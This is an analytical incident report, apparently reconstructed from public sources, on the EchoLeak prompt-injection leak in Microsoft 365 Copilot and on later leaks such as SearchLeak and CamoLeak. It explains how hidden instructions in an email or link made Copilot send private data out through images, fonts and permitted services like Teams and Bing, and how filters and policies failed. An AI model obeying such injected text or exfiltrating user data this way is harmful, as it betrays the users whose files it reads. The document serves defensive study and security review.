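The failed controls did not check where text had come from or where data would end up. The permission check covered who was reading the email, but not who had written it. The classifiers checked the email's wording, the link filter checked the form of a link, and the browser's policy checked only the first server that would receive the request. Although each of these checks was relevant, the gaps let an outsider's instruction pass through Copilot and determine where private data went.

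The failures also overlapped. One gap in the filter let through both the link and the image, so a single repair would have blocked both. The citations depended on a model that was already following the outsider's instructions, so they could not serve as an independent warning of those instructions.

The table below offers another comparison of the decisions. It shows which changes would also stop three variations on EchoLeak, each different in one respect. In the first column, the outsider's instructions are in a shared document. In the second, an assistant with more tools sends the data out in a message. In the third, the attacker tries to make Copilot give a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier, rather than to obtain data.

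| Change | Shared document | Data sent by a tool | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude outside email from Copilot's input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep all outside text apart from private files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improve the classifier | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Make the link filter complete | Yes | No | No |
| Load images only after a click | Partly | No | No |
| Stop the Teams service from fetching outside addresses | Partly | No | No |
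| List every source automatically | No, but the user may notice | No, but the user may notice | No, but the user may notice |

"Partly" means the data could still leave if the user clicked on something. The changes to the link filter, the images and the Teams service would work wherever the instructions came from, but they apply only to links and images. The two changes to the input would work whatever route the data took out, although excluding email does nothing about documents, and outside text could still be false even if it were kept apart.

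An assistant's tools are a realistic route for leaking data. Microsoft notes that an assistant able to write to a public code repository could leak data there, and that an attacker could use a tool's visible effects to extract information one bit at a time. The Copilot feature that drafts emails in Outlook guards against this by requiring the user to approve and send each message herself (documented). That protection disappears if Microsoft or a customer lets the assistant send messages on its own.

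On this comparison, sharing one input is the most important of the six decisions for preventing other leaks, and the gap in the link filter is the easiest to fix. An investigator could reasonably put both near the top of the report.

### Reddy and Gujral's table of defenses

Reddy and Gujral compared in more detail how eight defenses would work against each part of the attack. In the table below, "yes" means they expect the defense to work against that part, "no" means they expect it to fail, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

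| Defense | Scope violation | Classifier bypass | Link filter bypass | Automatic image | Permitted service | Zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and separate outside text | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Use only internal sources by default | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | No |
| Allow only approved output formats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | No |
| Allow or block particular web addresses | – | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
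| Strict content security policy | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval for outside content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Monitor outgoing data | – | – | – | – | – | No |

Three of the four defenses expected to stop the zero-click leak control what the browser or a server may contact, and the fourth relies on a person. At first sight, this strongly supports controlling where data can be sent instead of separating the inputs.

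But the table is theoretical, as Reddy and Gujral note in its caption. Although they write elsewhere that a "yes" indicates full coverage "in our tests", they state in their limitations section that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. The entries are therefore their judgments about what should happen. The reference to tests may be left over from an earlier plan or draft.

Some of the entries also conflict with the rest of the paper. Reddy and Gujral write that separating trusted from untrusted content "could have blocked EchoLeak", and that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Yet the table's last column has "no" for both defenses. Perhaps they meant that column to cover only what happens after the model has followed the outsider's instructions. If so, the entries make sense, but they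 understate the value of stopping the attack earlier.

The entries for outgoing controls are optimistic too. Copilot already had a content security policy, so Reddy and Gujral's "yes" applies only to a policy strict enough to exclude the Teams service. Whoever writes that policy has to know that the service is dangerous. Human approval works only if people read the request before they approve it. An investigator could use the table to choose defenses to test, but not as evidence that any of them works.

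### Is the shared input the basic flaw?

Gruss told Goldman that using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" is "the basic design flaw" in AI agents. He compared such an agent to a person who does everything they read.

Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for a model's use of trusted data on an outsider's instructions. He sees this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that every part of a system should have only the access it needs. An email from a stranger should have very little access, but in Copilot it could use everything the model could see. He compares the model to a program that runs with more rights than the person who starts it, which lets that person misuse it to reach data she couldn't otherwise access.

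Ravia argues that the new term will help engineers build better defenses. He cites the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold. He says that having a separate name for overflows in one area of memory, the stack, helped engineers develop a protection called the stack canary.

Willison doubts that EchoLeak needed a new term. He had seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and he thinks the underlying problem has always been that language models cannot account for where text came from once they are processing it. Aim also had a commercial reason to define a new category of flaw, since it had developed a product to protect against it. But the dispute is mainly about the name, because Willison has the same explanation for why the model obeyed the email.

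The main alternative to Aim's view is that a company can prevent the leak without solving this problem. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than depending on blocking every injection. It prefers "deterministic" defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Its guidance for builders of AI systems also advises them to assume injections are inevitable and to contain them.

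Microsoft also uses stack canaries as an example, and they fit its argument better than they fit Ravia's. A canary is a value that a program places in memory and checks later. If the value has changed, the program stops before an attacker can take control. The overflow still happens, but the attacker gains much less from it.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of three conditions for data theft helps show how Aim's and Microsoft's views fit together. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. Aim wants to keep the malicious text from acting on the private data, while Microsoft's argument relies largely on stopping the data from being sent out.

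The demonstrated attack supports Microsoft's argument up to a point. If the Teams service had not contacted the outsider's server, the private data would have stayed inside Microsoft's systems, even though the model had followed every instruction. But Microsoft already had controls on outgoing data, and its security page lists removing unnecessary routes out as one of Copilot's defenses. Aim still found a route that worked, because a guarantee about one route does not cover the others.

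An investigation report would differ considerably depending on which of these views the investigator accepted. If she accepted Aim's view, she would name the shared input as the main contributing factor and address her findings to everyone who builds assistants of this kind. She would treat the gap in the filter as a detail and consider a repair incomplete if it closed only that gap. If she accepted the alternative, she would name the filter and the permitted service as the main factors, and her findings would mostly concern Microsoft's engineering. A thorough repair of the outgoing controls could then be enough to close the case.

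In 2025, Microsoft described FIDES, a system it developed to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically through information-flow control. In information-flow control, a program labels data by its origin or secrecy and enforces rules about where the data may go. This provides the separation that Aim wants, but the rules can be in the software around the model, so the model doesn't have to learn to recognize an outsider's instructions. Gruss also told Goldman that the remedy could be in the models or in the applications built on them.

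Microsoft also worked with other companies and research institutes on a set of "design patterns" for securing agents. According to the project, these give firm protection in "specific scenarios", not in general. Other work still focuses on detection. TaskTracker, for example, checks the model's internal activity, rather than the text, for signs of an injection. In a public challenge that Microsoft ran to test such defenses, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts, which gives some idea of how many variations a classifier would have to handle.

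Microsoft's product changes in 2026 used both detection and separation. The Defender filter tries to detect malicious emails, while the new Copilot setting keeps all outside emails away from the model, whether or not they look malicious. The setting is the closest of these measures to what Aim asked for, but it removes useful information along with the attacks. Microsoft's notice includes no test results, so we can't tell from it how well separation works.

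This evidence suggests that the shared input is the factor most likely to lead to other leaks, and that controls on outgoing data would have been the most direct way to stop EchoLeak. It does not support Aim's view strongly enough for an investigator to call every assistant with a shared input unsafe, because some may have no way to send data out.

The changes Microsoft made to repair Copilot are unknown. A company spokesperson told Goldman in June 2025 that Microsoft had updated its products and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", but described neither. If the repair closed only the routes Aim had reported for getting data out, an outsider's email could still influence what Copilot did with private files, and an attacker would only need to find another route.

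## Organizational conditions and recommendations

Whether data can still leak from Copilot by other routes depends partly on who at Microsoft maintains and reviews its filters and lists, and on what happens when a researcher reports a gap. These are organizational conditions, which shape an event through how a company assigns, funds, reviews or communicates work. Much less is public about them than about the attack. Below, facts are documented and reasoning is inferred unless marked otherwise.

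### The five-month repair

Nearly everything known about the repair comes from Adir Gruss of Aim, in his interview with Goldman. Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. Gruss said the center called the finding "super groundbreaking". It then took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and teach them about the flaw and the possible defenses. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, but in May it found more security problems around it. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing.

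This is Aim's account, and Microsoft does not seem to have published its own. Gruss knew when Aim had sent its report and what Microsoft had replied, but he could only know secondhand what happened inside Microsoft. His company also sold protection for AI agents, and a flaw that Microsoft's engineers struggled to understand would advertise that product better than a routine one. Still, he told Goldman that the center wanted its customers to be secure, and he blamed the delay on the flaw's novelty, which is fairly generous to Microsoft.

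Kundu wrote in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after finding more flaws in May. Goldman wrote only that Microsoft "initially attempted a fix", which could also mean it released one that didn't fully work. An investigator would want to know which happened, because a failed release would raise questions about testing. Kundu's article appears to retell Goldman's, so it doesn't reliably show which happened.

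The delay may also have come from the need to coordinate several teams. The attack used Copilot, its content security policy and a Teams service, which different teams probably maintained (inferred). A repair that several teams have to agree on can be slow even if everyone understands the flaw. Microsoft also wrote in 2022 that its engineers look for variants and root causes while they prepare a fix. If that search turned up the new problems found in May, some of the delay came from being thorough.

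Gruss's remark about educating teams probably means that some product teams didn't know about the technique, though specialists at Microsoft did (inferred). Microsoft had built classifiers to detect it. On 28 April 2025, in the middle of the repair, Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) advised developers on the same technique. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The people who ran the Teams service may never have had a reason to think of the service as part of Copilot's defenses.

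It is unknown whether Microsoft took any temporary measure during those months, such as removing the Teams service from the permitted sites. Reddy and Gujral place both the discovery of the Teams route and the report to Microsoft in January. If they are right, Microsoft could have known about that route from the start.

### Earlier leaks of the same kind

Microsoft had seen this kind of leak before. Johann Rehberger, who reported the earlier image leak, describes several cases on his blog, Embrace The Red.

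The first was in Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant for web search. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, text on a web page, even in a comment or an advertisement, could make the assistant leak private data through an image that loaded automatically. EchoLeak later leaked data the same way. Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat included a content security policy that permitted images from four Bing sites.

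A few months later, Rehberger found a similar leak in Azure AI Playground, where developers try out models. He considered it less serious because outside text usually entered the conversation only if the user pasted it in. As far as he could tell, Microsoft fixed the leak by altering the model's text so that the page no longer displayed an image (Embrace The Red, *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*).

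The closest case to EchoLeak was also in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* gives the dates. On 17 January, Rehberger reported that Copilot could hide data from the user inside a link. The response center closed his report the next day as low severity. He objected that the flaw would be more serious as part of a longer attack, and got no reply. On 10 February, he sent a complete attack, in which instructions in an email or a shared document made Copilot search for the user's other emails and put their contents in a link, which leaked the data if the user clicked it. Microsoft opened a case three days later.

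| Product | Full report | Fix | Time taken | Did the user have to click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 days | No |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 days | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 February 2024 | By 2 July 2024 | At most 143 days | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May or June 2025 | About five months | No |

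Rehberger told Microsoft on 2 July 2024 that his attack no longer worked, so the actual fix may have come earlier. Gruss called EchoLeak's five-month repair time very long, and it is more than twice as long as the Bing Chat repair took. But the 2024 repair may have taken nearly as long as EchoLeak's. Perhaps Copilot is harder to repair than a simpler chat product because it is connected to so much else.

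Other researchers found related leaks. In June 2024 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, fixed a data leak through images in its programming assistant by blocking images from untrusted sites (Willison, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). That August Willison wrote about a demonstration by the security researcher Michael Bargury in which a user asked Copilot to summarize an email. The email contained hidden instructions for Copilot to look up a fact in the company's files and then run one of two web searches, depending on the answer. The choice of search could reveal the answer to an outsider. The information left through a feature Copilot was allowed to use, much as EchoLeak's data left through Teams (inferred).

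An investigator could infer from these cases that Microsoft tended to block the particular route described in each report. That inference would be tentative, because Microsoft said in 2025 that it also looks for variants, and the details of these fixes are mostly unknown. Rehberger asked for details of the 2024 fix so that others in the industry could learn from it, but got no response.

The report that Microsoft closed in January 2024 suggests another condition, that reviewers who rate each flaw by itself can underrate one that becomes dangerous in combination with others. For example, a filter's failure to catch one form of link looks minor until someone finds a way to use it. But this is a single report, and Microsoft acted quickly once it saw the complete attack.

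### What hindsight would add unfairly

Anyone who knows about EchoLeak can easily pick out the earlier reports and read them as a warning. Microsoft received Rehberger's reports over about ten months, among many others. The total is unknown, but Microsoft says indirect prompt injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI flaws people report to it. An investigator should read a sample of the other reports from the same period before concluding that Rehberger's stood out.

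It would also be unfair to conclude from the leaks that Microsoft was unusually careless. Willison lists earlier examples of the image leak in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and other products. When Rehberger wrote about the Azure leak, OpenAI had declined to fix the problem in ChatGPT. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 account of his later work on Copilot, he writes that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem.

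A fairer standard is what a competent engineer with these reports could have been expected to test by the end of 2024. She could have sent Copilot instructions in an outside email, since Rehberger had already done so. She could also have tried every valid way of writing a link or an image, since links and images had both already leaked data. Whether she should have tested if a permitted Microsoft site would contact an outsider's server is less clear. Bargury's demonstration suggested it might, but used a different feature.

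### Questions that only internal records can answer

The questions below concern decisions inside Microsoft. The answers are unknown, but some public evidence would give an investigator a place to start.

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who owned the list of permitted sites, and who approved the entry for Teams? | The list's change history and approvals |
| Who accepted the risk of combining outside email with private files at launch? | Design reviews and the launch approval |
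| Which tests used emails from outside senders? | Test plans and results |
| Why was the April fix not enough? | The response center's case file |
| Which logs support the statement that no customer was affected? | The searches Microsoft ran and the dates they covered |

The best evidence about the permitted sites dates from after the repair. In October 2025, Rehberger noticed that the list differed depending on which Microsoft site hosted Copilot. Some entries were for test versions of Microsoft's services, and some contained what looked like employees' usernames. He concluded that Microsoft did not control the lists tightly. This is reasonable, but he was observing from outside Microsoft, and an entry containing an employee's username could still have gone through a formal review. The lists may also have changed since January 2025.

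It is unknown whether anyone formally accepted the risk of injection through outside email when Copilot launched. Microsoft now advises builders of AI systems to assess the risk of injection while designing the interface, prompts and architecture. An investigator would examine the reasons of Copilot's designers if they assessed the risk from outside email and accepted it, or how the review missed that risk if nobody considered it.

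Microsoft says its own staff staged attacks on Copilot and that it hired an outside company, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of the assistant. Casaba looked for ordinary security flaws and for the risks on OWASP's list of the ten main risks to language model applications. Prompt injection is first in the list's 2025 edition. Microsoft says it resolved what Casaba found, and customers can download the assessment. Microsoft's page about the tests is undated, so they may have come before or after Aim's discovery, and Microsoft doesn't say there whether the testers sent any emails from outside.

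Microsoft may have answered some of these questions already. In 2022 it wrote that its teams hold a post-incident review after addressing a flaw, to find problems and improve how they work. It did not commit to publishing these reviews, and it is not known whether it held one for EchoLeak. Engineers may speak more freely in a private review, which is also why ICAO protects witness statements. But other companies that build assistants can't learn from unpublished reviews.

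Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft promised in April 2024 to publish root causes using the CWE catalog. For EchoLeak, Microsoft has published a single weakness class as the root cause, which covers none of the questions in the table.

### The evidence behind "no customers affected"

An attack like EchoLeak could leave traces in at least two places. Microsoft's servers may have recorded the Teams service contacting an outside address, and Copilot's stored answers could contain the image that carried the data (inferred). It is unknown whether Microsoft searched either.

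Customers could have done some checking themselves. According to Microsoft, a company can keep its users' prompts and Copilot's answers in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. Microsoft's documentation also describes an audit log that shows who used Copilot, when, and which files and emails Copilot opened. An administrator could look in the log for emails from strangers and then read the answers Copilot gave at the time.

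But she could have looked back at most 180 days, which is how long Microsoft keeps the audit log under its standard plan. If she had started on 11 June 2025, the day of the advisory, the log would have gone back to 13 December 2024. That covers the months after Aim's discovery, when few people are likely to have known about the flaw, but not earlier attacks by someone who had found it before Aim did. Companies with the premium plan could keep the log for a year, or up to ten years with an extension.

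The log may also have been incomplete. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the startup Pistachio, noticed that Copilot could summarize a document without the log recording which document it was. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* reports that the user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the document. In his post for Pistachio, Korman warned that any company that had used Copilot before 18 August 2025 might have gaps in its log.

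The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email. That instruction might have had the same effect as Korman's request and kept the email out of the log entirely (inferred), but no one seems to have tested this. The flaw affected the logs that customers see, and Microsoft's internal records may have been complete.

Korman also wrote that Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the gaps, because it rated the flaw Important and issues CVEs only for Critical cloud flaws. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* likewise records that Microsoft reportedly did not notify customers. An administrator who checked her log for signs of EchoLeak in June could therefore have been falsely reassured.

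Microsoft has since improved the log. Its February 2026 documentation lists a field, absent from the November 2025 version, that shows whether Copilot detected an injection in a file or email. The field would not have flagged Aim's email, though, because the classifiers failed to detect it.

An investigator should record "no known harm" as documented and "no harm" as unknown. Microsoft could change the "no harm" rating by publishing what it searched.

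### Five draft recommendations

The five recommendations below are drafts based on public evidence. Microsoft's internal structure is mostly unknown, so some recommendations are addressed to functions within the company rather than actual teams.

| Recommendation | Addressee | What it responds to | How to check completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before showing an answer, check every address the browser would contact and block any that is not approved | Copilot's engineers | The gap in the link filter and the automatic loading of images | Outside testers try all known ways of loading material, in every app that includes Copilot, and none of them reaches an outside server |
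| Give the list of permitted sites one owner, and restrict any listed service that fetches outside addresses | Copilot's security managers | The Teams service | Every entry has an approver, a reason and a review date, and testers cannot send data out through any of them |
| Publish tests of the setting that excludes outside email, and decide whether to turn it on by default | Copilot's product managers | The shared input | The results and the reasons for the decision are public before general release in June 2027 |
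| Put one person in charge of each repair that involves several products, and review minor flaws as possible parts of a larger attack | Microsoft Security Response Center | The slow repair and the report closed in January 2024 | The center publishes how long such repairs take, and an outside reviewer checks a sample of closed reports |
| Explain the evidence for "Exploited: No" | Microsoft Security Response Center | The unsupported statement about customers | The advisory lists the kinds of logs searched and the dates they cover |

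The check on addresses has to cover everything a browser loads, not only links and images, because Rehberger later got data out of Copilot by having the browser load a font. He suggests that Microsoft adopt a defense used by Google and OpenAI, whose assistants automatically open an address only if a search engine has already indexed it. An address containing a stolen password would not be in the index. Rehberger warns that small amounts of data can still get out, but the defense would make large thefts harder.

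The recommendation on outside email deliberately stops short of asking Microsoft to turn the setting on for everyone. Turning it on would have kept Aim's email away from the model, but the setting also hides useful mail, and without test results an investigator can't tell whether the protection is worth that loss. Microsoft might also find a way to separate outside text from private files that hides less useful mail.

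The proposed changes at the response center have the weakest support because they rest on Gruss's account and one closed report. If the case file showed that one person had already been in charge of the EchoLeak repair, an investigator should drop that part.

Explaining the evidence for "Exploited: No" would help customers decide whether to search their own records while they still have them, though it would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft might object that attackers could learn how it detects them, but it could describe the kinds of logs it checked and the dates they cover without revealing what it looks for in them.

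No one could make Microsoft respond to any of this, since ICAO's ninety-day deadline for replies binds only countries.

### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft hasn't described its fix, so it may already have carried out some of these recommendations. In June 2025 it promised further defenses but gave no list or deadline, so no one outside the company can tell whether it has kept that promise.

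A month later Microsoft published a long article about its defenses against indirect prompt injection. The article doesn't mention EchoLeak. Microsoft says that it blocks known ways of getting data out, including images and "certain untrusted links", and that it is investing in design changes that would give firmer guarantees. This is the closest it has come to the recommended check on addresses, but EchoLeak had got past an earlier block of this kind.

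The same article explains that Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data. This is a sensible way to sort reports, since some injections only produce a silly answer. But it could lead reviewers to dismiss an injection that is harmless only because nobody has yet found a way to use it to leak data.

In June 2026 Microsoft published a guide for security teams investigating incidents that involve Copilot. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the guide shows them how to build a timeline of a user's activity and list the files and emails Copilot used. The guide also warns that "audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", so investigators have to find the text elsewhere. The guide should make future attacks easier to trace, but by the time it was published, most companies' audit logs from early 2025 would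 have expired.

According to Microsoft's notice, the email filter that followed in July is on by default, but only for companies with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or a Microsoft 365 E5 license. A company could therefore have Copilot without the filter (inferred). Office 365 IT Pros guesses that Microsoft is giving the setting that excludes outside email an unusually long preview to measure how well it works. If so, Microsoft may soon have the test results it would publish under the recommendation.

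In another article, Microsoft gives a different kind of evidence that its defenses are improving, writing that in several cases reported attacks on Copilot "could no longer be reproduced". This is encouraging, but an old attack can stop working because a classifier has learned to recognize its wording, and a reworded version might still succeed. The recommended checks therefore depend on outside testers trying new attacks instead of repeating old ones.

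## Which lessons each document keeps or loses

Outside testers can try new attacks on an assistant only if they know where earlier ones got through. For EchoLeak, an engineer could start from the security advisory, Ravia's write-up or a reconstructed investigation, and each would give her a different list of things to check.

In this section, a document keeps a lesson if a competent reader at another company, given only that document, could name the condition and check her own product for it. She can't follow links or look up the CVE number.

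Suppose she builds an assistant that searches a law firm's files. She learns from the advisory that outsiders could obtain information from Copilot through "Ai command injection". She might guess that someone had hidden instructions in a document, but she wouldn't learn that Copilot had a link filter, so she would have no reason to test her own filter. Ravia lists the forms of link that Copilot's filter missed, which she could try on her assistant right away.

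The first three lessons in the table below are about running Copilot rather than building an assistant, so the reader for those is an administrator whose company uses Copilot, and she checks her own list of work. "Partly" means the reader could name the condition but not check for it properly. The words in parentheses grade the evidence behind the investigation's entry.

| Lesson | Security advisory | Finder's write-up | Reconstructed investigation |
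|---|---|---|---|
| Whether customers must act now | Kept | Partly | Kept, but too late to help (documented) |
| How urgent the flaw is compared with others | Kept | Lost | Partly (documented) |
| A stable identifier | Kept | Lost | Kept (documented) |
| Outside text and private files shared the model's input | Lost | Kept | Kept (documented) |
| The link filter missed some valid forms | Lost | Kept | Kept (documented) |
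| A permitted service fetched outside addresses | Lost | Kept | Kept (documented) |
| The first fix was not enough | Lost | Lost | Partly (documented, reason unknown) |
| The repair crossed team boundaries | Lost | Lost | Partly (inferred) |
| Earlier reports had described similar leaks | Lost | Lost | Kept (documented) |
| Proof that the leak harmed nobody | Lost | Lost | Lost (unknown) |

The write-up does poorly on the first three rows. Ravia calls the flaw EchoLeak and doesn't give its CVE number, so an administrator couldn't match his article to an entry in her company's records. He writes that her organization was probably at risk "until recently", which implies a fix, but he also recommends Aim's own protective product, so she could finish the article unsure whether she had to do anything.

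The write-up does as well as the investigation on the three technical rows, and better in one respect, because it lists the exact link forms to test. A reconstruction that leaves out attack text can only advise an engineer to try every valid form.

The investigation's advantage over the write-up is therefore mostly in the last four rows, which have the least evidence. Of those rows, only the one on earlier reports is marked "kept", because Rehberger published his cases with dates. The two "partly" entries below the technical rows might become "kept" with Microsoft's case file. No document proves the leak harmed nobody, but the reconstruction names logs that could show an attack, so another company could check whether its own logs would show one.

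These grades are judgments that depend on how much the reader already knows. Willison, who knew of many similar attacks, could probably have guessed much of EchoLeak from the advisory's one sentence. It would be fairer to give each document to a different group of engineers and compare the checks they came up with, but no one seems to have tried this.

### What an investigation loses

The advisory's main advantage is speed. According to GCVE's copy of the record, Microsoft published the CVE entry at 13:22 UTC on 11 June 2025, and CISA had added to it by 13:44. If an investigation had begun that day and met ICAO's twelve-month target, its report would have come out in June 2026, by which time researchers had found several more leaks in Copilot. Investigators could issue urgent recommendations earlier, but with less evidence.

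Programs can also read a CVE entry. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, has a file that lists its product as unaffected by EchoLeak. A customer's software can use such a file to dismiss the flaw without anyone reading about it. But no program can compare a recommendation such as "give the list of permitted sites one owner" with a company's software inventory.

Advisories also cover far more flaws. Microsoft's June 2026 release addressed 206, a record for the monthly program, according to the news summaries in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). GCVE's scorecard for Microsoft covers 4,921 CVE records from a 180-day period, or about 27 a day. The outside review at OpenAI took three people six days on site, which is 18 working days. At that rate, the on-site work for 4,921 flaws would take

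4,921 × 18 = 88,578 working days,

or about 490 people working every day for the whole 180 days. Investigators would have to choose a handful of events.

A large set of short entries can also show a pattern that no single investigation would. A search of the public records turns up at least eight more Microsoft advisories about information leaks from its Copilot products, published between October 2025 and June 2026. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reports three from a single day, 7 May 2026. The count shows that leaks kept occurring, but it is harder to tell whether they had the same cause.

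### An advisory with almost the same sentence

GCVE's copy of the October 2025 record for CVE-2025-59252 has the same title, score of 9.3 and eight base ratings as EchoLeak's. The description gives the cause as "command injection" and otherwise differs from EchoLeak's by a few words. An engineer who knew about EchoLeak would want to know if the same thing had happened again, and that is difficult to tell from such similar records.

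The resemblance comes partly from later edits. Microsoft published the flaw on 9 October under the title "M365 Copilot Spoofing Vulnerability" with a score of 6.5, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) confirms. Spoofing means passing something off as something else. The change history in CVEFeed's copy shows that on 22 November Microsoft raised the ratings to match EchoLeak's. On 11 December it replaced the words "perform spoofing" with "disclose information".

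The new wording is probably correct. Even in October, Microsoft had rated the harm to confidentiality High and the harm to integrity None, which fits a leak rather than a deception. But other databases had already copied the first version. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-41484 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a flaw that could misrepresent Copilot's responses and confuse users, so a reader who relied on it would look for misleading responses instead of a data leak.

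The remaining differences from EchoLeak are inconclusive. The CVE-2025-59252 record lists the affected product as Word Copilot, so the flaw may have been in a different part of the service. CISA rated EchoLeak as automatable and CVE-2025-59252 as not automatable, but it did so in October, when Microsoft's ratings still listed user interaction as required. In February 2026, Microsoft moved EchoLeak to a different weakness class and left CVE-2025-59252 in the old one. It gave no reason, so the change may reflect a real difference between the flaws or only an inconsistent cleanup of old records.

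Microsoft's template sentence doesn't help either, because it appears in advisories for different leaks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) and *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) contain it with small changes to the product's name. It also appears in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), which covers Rehberger's leak through a font, and in Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak, a leak through an image and Bing.

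A short calculation shows what this means for a reader who is trying to estimate the odds that EchoLeak's cause recurred:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this sentence if the cause recurred ÷ chance of this sentence if it did not)

If Microsoft would write the same sentence in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The reader learns that Copilot had another leak, but not what caused it. The finder could explain the cause, but there seems to be no public technical account of CVE-2025-59252. Positive Technologies' page shows the name "Es7Evam", which resembles the first name of Estevam Arantes, the Microsoft researcher who found a Copilot flaw in 2026. If they are the same person, Microsoft's own staff may have found this leak while looking for variants, but that is a guess.

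### SearchLeak

The data security company Varonis found the SearchLeak flaw and describes it in detail in *SearchLeak* (2026). The flaw was in Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published its findings eleven days later.

The attack began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page. As The Next Web points out, ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the employee had typed it. Copilot searched her mailbox and wrote what it found, such as the title of an email containing a security code, into the address of an image.

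Microsoft's safeguard against this converted any active content in an answer to plain text, which a browser doesn't act on, but only after Copilot finished writing the answer. The page displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

The content security policy, which should have been the last barrier, blocked direct requests to the attacker's server but allowed requests to Bing. When a user gives Bing's image search the address of an image, Bing's server fetches that address, so the attacker's server received the private data from Bing. The policy had failed in much the same way in EchoLeak a year earlier, when the data went through Teams.

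An engineer who had learned EchoLeak's lesson about the permitted service would have been well prepared for this. She would have checked the list of permitted sites for any that fetch outside addresses. Ravia had published Copilot's list, and it included Bing.

The lesson about the link filter would have helped less. EchoLeak's filter missed some forms of link, so the natural test is to try them all. In Enterprise Search, each form might have ended up as harmless text in the finished answer, and the engineer could have concluded that the safeguard worked unless she also watched what the browser did before the answer was complete. A recommendation to check every address "before showing an answer" covers this only if engineers apply it to unfinished answers.

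Keeping outside emails away from private files would not have stopped SearchLeak, because its instructions arrived as the user's own request. For that separation to help, Copilot would have had to treat a prompt from a link as outside text. A stricter control on outgoing requests would have stopped the leak. This weakens the case for regarding the shared input as EchoLeak's most important lesson for preventing other leaks.

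Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak contains none of this. It has the same fields as the one for EchoLeak and doesn't mention images, Bing or the link. The score is 6.5 because Microsoft rated user interaction "Required" this time. CVEFeed's copy shows that the NVD rated it "None" and scored the flaw 7.5. The "None" rating is hard to defend because the attack needs a click.

The advisory's account of the cause varies between copies. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) attributes SearchLeak to "missing authentication", not command injection, and scores it 7.5. The page probably combines two versions of the advisory, because its temporal score of 5.7 follows from a base score of 6.5. Neither cause, as stated, would lead an engineer to check her list of permitted sites. Varonis advises this directly and warns that any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users could become a route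 for leaking data.

### Other leaks since EchoLeak

SearchLeak was one of several leaks. The table below lists five whose workings are public, in the order Microsoft or GitHub fixed them.

| Leak | Product | Reported | Fixed | How the instructions got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoLeak | GitHub Copilot Chat | June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | Prompt injection | Images, through GitHub's own image service |
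| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | A prompt in a link | Copilot fetched an outside address |
| Rehberger's font leak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | A shared document | The browser loaded a font |
| SearchLeak | Copilot Enterprise Search | Not public | By 4 June 2026 | A prompt in a link | An image, through Bing |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | A prompt in a link | Copilot fetched an outside address |

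CamoLeak is the incident most similar to EchoLeak. *CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Omer Mayraz discovered the leak, which exposed secrets and source code from private projects. The software company MintMCP explains that the data left through Camo, the service GitHub normally uses to display outside images safely. GitHub had blocked images from untrusted sites after an earlier leak in 2024, but it trusted Camo. GitHub responded by turning off all images in the assistant.

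CamoLeak also shows a weakness in one of the defenses that Reddy and Gujral recommend, a server that fetches images on the browser's behalf. Camo was roughly this kind of server, which can still leak data if an attacker can influence which images the assistant requests from it.

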